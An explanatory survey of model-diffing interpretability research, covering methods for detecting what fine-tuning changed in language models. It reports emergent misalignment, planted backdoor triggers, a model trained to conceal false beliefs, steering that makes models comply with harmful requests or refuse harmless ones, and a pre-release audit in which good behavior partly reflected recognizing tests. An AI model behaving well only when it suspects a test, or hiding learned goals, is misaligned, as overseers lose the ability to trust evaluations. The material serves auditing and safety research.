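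Minder and colleagues gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5, which had to work out what the model had learned. Other agents could only chat with the two models. A second language model graded the answers from 1 to 5, where 2 meant that the agent had identified the broad topic or behavior.

| Evidence | Prompts the agent could try | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
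| ADL | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| ADL | none | 82% | 24% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agents with ADL did much better even when they could not ask any questions. Chatting with the taboo models was enough, because their replies openly revealed that they were playing a guessing game.

### Why planted models may be too easy

Minder and colleagues argue that their result shows a problem with the test models. When every training example is about baking, a model can reduce its training loss by always leaning toward baking. To test this, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activations along the average difference with the original model's. All three models they tried became worse at predicting the fine-tuning data, and two became better at predicting ordinary text, so the trace was at least partly overfitting.

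Mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of the trace. One ordinary text for every ten training documents weakened it considerably, and with equal amounts, the agents no longer averaged above 2. Some models then also learned the false facts less well, which may partly explain the weaker trace.

Chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace. Fine-tuning for a moderately specialized field left a weaker trace than narrow fine-tuning did, though ADL could still partly detect it. The 91% success rate therefore applies to models fine-tuned on one narrow subject. It is little evidence of how ADL would perform on the long and varied training that turns a base model into a commercial assistant, which is the case that matters most for safety.

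### Delta-Crosscoder against other methods

Kassem and colleagues tested Delta-Crosscoder, their crosscoder for narrow fine-tuning, on ten models with planted behaviors. They counted a method as successful on a model if it found a latent for which both the activating text and the effects of steering matched the planted behavior.

| Method | Successes out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Delta-Crosscoder | 10 |
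| Crosscoder with designated shared latents | 6 |
| BatchTopK crosscoder, 200 active latents | 4 or 5 |
| BatchTopK crosscoder, 400 active latents | 4 |

The paper gives both figures for the version with 200 active latents. The lead over the second-best method is also less broad than it looks, because six of the ten models are variations on emergent misalignment, made by giving three kinds of bad advice to one Llama model and one Qwen model. The second-best method missed the three Llama versions and one false-fact model, so three of its four failures may have a common cause.

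Steering gave good evidence that the latents affected behavior. Before fine-tuning, the model disagreed that professional bakers recommend preheating to 450°F, but adding the baking latent's direction made it agree. In the misaligned models, one latent controlled harmful advice and another controlled refusals. Adding the refusal latent's direction made a model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it made the model comply with harmful ones. The latent for harmful advice was better at producing bad behavior in the original model than at removing it from the fine-tuned one, which suggests it wasn't the only cause. In the cat-loving model, steering had weak and inconsistent effects unless the prompt asked about favorite animals.

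Kassem and colleagues report no method-level false positives for Delta-Crosscoder, but they use that term for when a method finds nothing relevant in a model, which is a false negative. They examined three latents per model, and in most cases only the top-ranked one controlled the behavior, so an auditor would still have to test and reject the others.

Delta-Crosscoder was also compared with ADL. A language model saw five texts that strongly activated the latent and two steered answers, then guessed what the fine-tuned model had learned. Delta-Crosscoder's grades were similar to ADL's for false facts and emergent misalignment. Both methods got perfect grades on taboo, and ADL did better on subliminal learning. ADL was not retested under the same conditions; its grades were the best published for each task. ADL's agent could question the models, which Delta-Crosscoder did not need. But ADL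 only has to average some activations, while Delta-Crosscoder trained on about 200 million tokens. The autoencoder has yet to show a clear advantage on narrow fine-tuning.

In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, which tested a planted trigger, an autoencoder trained on the differences between activations also outperformed a crosscoder, the more complex design. The paper suggests that the trigger shifts the activations in roughly the same way each time, so subtracting the base activations makes it stand out. It also cites evidence that an L1 penalty makes crosscoders worse and that BatchTopK is substantially better at recovering features, so the size of the gap may depend on which kind of crosscoder is used.

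### Emergent misalignment and personas

Model diffing has also helped explain emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow task affects its conduct in general. This surprised researchers when they first observed it in 2025, and the cause was unclear. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) investigated why this happens. As Kassem and colleagues describe the method, OpenAI's researchers ran a sparse autoencoder on a model before and after fine-tuning, calculated how much each latent's activation had changed, and searched about 1,000 top latents for relevant ones. They found latents for personas, or characters that a model can adopt, and could strengthen or suppress the misalignment by steering with these latents.

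These directions existed before fine-tuning, which only made the model use them reliably. Both models may represent a persona equally well even if only one regularly adopts it, so a search for latents found only in the fine-tuned model could miss these directions.

A persona latent found in a misaligned model might merely describe the misbehavior. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) instead identifies persona directions before creating any misaligned model, then tests their effects by intervening on them, with random directions as a control. This is stronger evidence that fine-tuning uses directions the model already had.

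Bad medical advice also contains medical vocabulary, which can obscure the more important change. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) therefore compares the misaligned model with one fine-tuned on harmless data from the same field. Suppose that two latents have these average activations:

```
                              medical terms    villain
original model                     1.0           0.1
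trained on good advice             3.0           0.1
trained on bad advice              3.1           0.9
```

The latent for medical terms rises by 2.1 relative to the original model, while the one for villains rises by only 0.8. Relative to the model trained on good advice, the medical latent rises by 0.1 and the villain latent by 0.8, so the villain latent ranks first. The method selects the 200 latents with the largest increases in each field, and researchers then choose among them by reading descriptions of what activates them. Those choices depend on judgement, so they still need causal tests.

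### Audits before release

Anthropic has used model diffing to examine its own models before release. Its 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* compares an early snapshot from the later stages of training with the final model. Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on one snapshot, checked that it also worked on others, and looked for the latents whose average activation had changed most.

On tests that tempt the model to misbehave, latents for fake or fictional content were among the ten whose activation increased most. For one set of tests, Anthropic measured activations only on the prompts, so the increase there could not have come from the model's own remarks about being tested. These increases raised the possibility that the final model behaved well partly because it recognized the tests.

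Anthropic checked this on 100 of the scenarios. In more than 80% of them, the final model remarked that it might be in a test, and it never misbehaved. The researchers then suppressed 14 directions related to fiction or testing, one at a time. Each suppression reduced the remarks, and some led to misbehavior in at most 8–9% of scenarios. Suppressing ten random latents caused no misbehavior. Without steering, the earlier Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the same scenarios.

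Recognizing tests therefore seems to explain some of the good behavior, but probably not all of it. The effect varied between sets of tests, and the latents only weakly predicted which answers from an earlier snapshot would be bad. Anthropic also couldn't rule out that some directions combined the idea of a test with ethical behavior, in which case suppressing them would weaken both.

The same audit compared outputs by a method from the interpretability company Goodfire, which Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* introduced. A model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, before converting the scores into probabilities. The method exaggerates the change in these scores:

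amplified = new + α(new − old).

Suppose the odds of starting a strange answer were 1 to 100,000 in the old model and are 1 to 5,000 in the new one, a 20-fold increase. If the other tokens' scores haven't changed, setting α = 1 multiplies the odds by 20 again, to 1 to 250. A tester would need far fewer attempts to see the strange answer. Amplifying the change from Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 made remarks about testing more frequent and often earlier. It also made the model blunter with users who had their facts wrong.

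The remarks about testing had already become more common during training, so the diff was not the only evidence of the problem. It showed that the change was also present inside the model and gave Anthropic specific latents to suppress.

In February 2026, Anthropic reported a similar comparison in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 and found no particularly concerning patterns. Latents for AI in science fiction had become less active on tests of misbehavior, and latents for factual accuracy had become more active on tests of honesty. One for spiritual content had become more active across many kinds of test, for reasons not given in the card. Researchers picked these examples by hand from the latents that had changed most, so they could have missed a harmful change that was small or that none of the prompts triggered.

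### Llama and Qwen

Developers often replace a model with one that has a different architecture, and outsiders may want to compare models from different companies. Jiralerspong and Bricken used their Dedicated Feature Crosscoder to compare Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, from Meta, with Qwen3 8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. The two models divide text into different tokens, so the researchers first had to align matching stretches of text. They trained the crosscoder on 100 million pairs of activations, half from web pages and half from chats.

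One of the latents reserved for Qwen was for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refused a question about Tiananmen Square, but strengthening the latent made it produce propaganda, and suppressing the latent led to a more truthful answer. Narrower latents dealt with Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending to other countries. Llama's latents included one for American exceptionalism, which turned a balanced answer into an assertion of American superiority.

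Jiralerspong and Bricken steered each model with the two main latents on 30 prompts and had Claude Opus 4.1 rate the answers. Each latent had a strong effect in its own model and almost none in the other. For a second check that didn't depend on the crosscoder, they trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's. They used it to translate a latent's direction, steered both models and rated the similarity of the results from 1 to 5. The exclusivity score is

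6 − similarity,

so 5 means that the effect did not carry over at all. All the political latents scored 5. A poor map would also give a high score, and Jiralerspong and Bricken treat the score only as indirect evidence.

A second comparison, between OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and a DeepSeek model based on Qwen3 8B, found a GPT-OSS latent that controlled refusals on copyright grounds. Strengthening it made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, while suppressing it made the model try to reproduce protected texts, though it mostly made them up. Earlier work had led the researchers to expect the political latents, but they had not known about this one, so it is better evidence that the method can find differences nobody was looking for.

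These successes come from a much longer list of supposedly exclusive latents, most of which did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behavior. Jiralerspong and Bricken filtered the list by automatic descriptions and then tested the promising ones, and they recommend the method only as a first screening. The results also depended on chance. The broad latent for the Chinese Communist Party appeared in every training run, but the American one and the narrower Chinese ones were missing from some.

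Even a truly exclusive latent doesn't show that the other model lacks the concept. Llama can describe the Chinese government's positions, but it has no single direction that works like Qwen's. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, similarly recommends treating every exclusive feature as a hypothesis, because fine-tuning can rotate a feature's direction and current methods can't distinguish a rotated feature from a new one.

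It is also unclear how much the reserved latents help. An ordinary crosscoder trained on Llama and Qwen found only one broad latent for the Chinese Communist Party, and it was less exclusive. But *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026), which studies a model trained by reinforcement learning to use software tools, found no significant difference between the two designs. Correct tool use in the first model rose by an average of 32.9 percentage points with ordinary crosscoders and 30.5 with dedicated ones. The unwanted effect on the second model was 8.9 and 6.1 points respectively, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

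### Letting a language model read the answers

A simpler approach compares only what the models write, not their internals. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) gave two models the same 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. A language model listed the differences between each pair of answers. The researchers then grouped similar differences, and a language model summarized each group as a hypothesis, such as "Model A gives more harmful advice".

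They compared this with a method that passes the two models' answers to a third model and uses a sparse autoencoder to find latents in the third model that are active more often for one set of answers. Both methods use only the text of the answers, so the study doesn't show whether reading answers is as good as using a crosscoder.

A language model then judged each hypothesis on 500 new prompts. Frequency is the share of prompts on which the described behavior occurs, and accuracy is the share of those prompts on which the hypothesis is right about which model shows it. One hypothesis about harmful advice applied to 17 of the 500 prompts (a frequency of 3.4%) and was right on all 17 (an accuracy of 100%).

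| Models compared | Known difference | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B before and after training on risky financial advice | Harmful advice | Both methods found it |
| Gemma 2 9B before and after training to assume that the user is a woman | The assumption | Neither method found it |
| Two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | None known in advance | Both found changes in style and formatting |

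The language model and autoencoder methods had similar accuracy and frequency overall. The language model's hypotheses were more general and usually better supported when checked against the original answers. Only the language model method detected that the misaligned Qwen wrote much shorter answers, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496. For Gemini, it described the newer version as using tables to organize information, while the autoencoder method described it as using more vertical bars and hyphens. These descriptions scored 3.0 and 1.33 for generality on a scale from 1 to 5. A count confirmed that the share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%.

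Reading the models' answers is probably the best way to start looking for obvious changes in style or behavior. It requires no access to the models' internals, works even when their architectures differ, and produces descriptions people can understand.

### What the answers leave out

The Gemma result shows the main weakness of comparing answers, which is that it can only find differences the prompts bring out. Kempf and colleagues later found that few of their prompts were relevant to the model's assumption about the user, and that even on those prompts its answers revealed the assumption rarely and inconsistently. The methods found real differences, such as shorter answers and more factual errors, but these were side effects of the training.

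If a behavior occurs on a fraction p of prompts, the chance of seeing it at least once in n prompts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a behavior appears on one prompt in 10,000, a sample of 1,000 prompts has about a 10% chance of showing it at least once. A single odd answer might still not be enough for the method to form a hypothesis. If the behavior requires a secret trigger that nobody types, no number of ordinary prompts will reveal it.

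A model's logits contain more information than its answers, because they show how likely each token was even if the model didn't choose it. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) uses logits to compare a fine-tuned model with its base on ordinary web text. At each position, the method subtracts the base model's logit for every token from the fine-tuned model's and lists the 100 tokens with the largest increases. It then counts how many lists each token appears on. With 1,000 texts and 30 positions in each, there are 30,000 lists. If "cake" is on thousands of them, fine-tuning has probably taught the model something about cake, even if the model never mentions cake in its answers.

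Diff Mining, which uses only model outputs, found more relevant tokens than ADL, which uses activations, in every mixture of training data that Kocher and colleagues tried. One mixture had twice as much ordinary text as fine-tuning data. Diff Mining also helped an agent identify the training topic more accurately, and it did better on the diluted models where ADL had failed.

A harder test used a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Its developers had taught it 52 false beliefs about what AI training rewards, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, and then trained it to conceal them. Diff Mining found tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs, including "chocolate" and the names of several programming languages. An auditor would still have to question the model about these tokens, since "chocolate" alone isn't enough to show that the model believes chocolate improves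 a recipe's score.

The choice of text still affects the results. A belief about color words in Spanish answers left no clear sign when the text came from English web pages, but color words appeared when Kocher and colleagues used Spanish or multilingual text. Diff Mining also requires both models to use the same tokens and needs their full logits, which a tester who can only chat with a model doesn't have.
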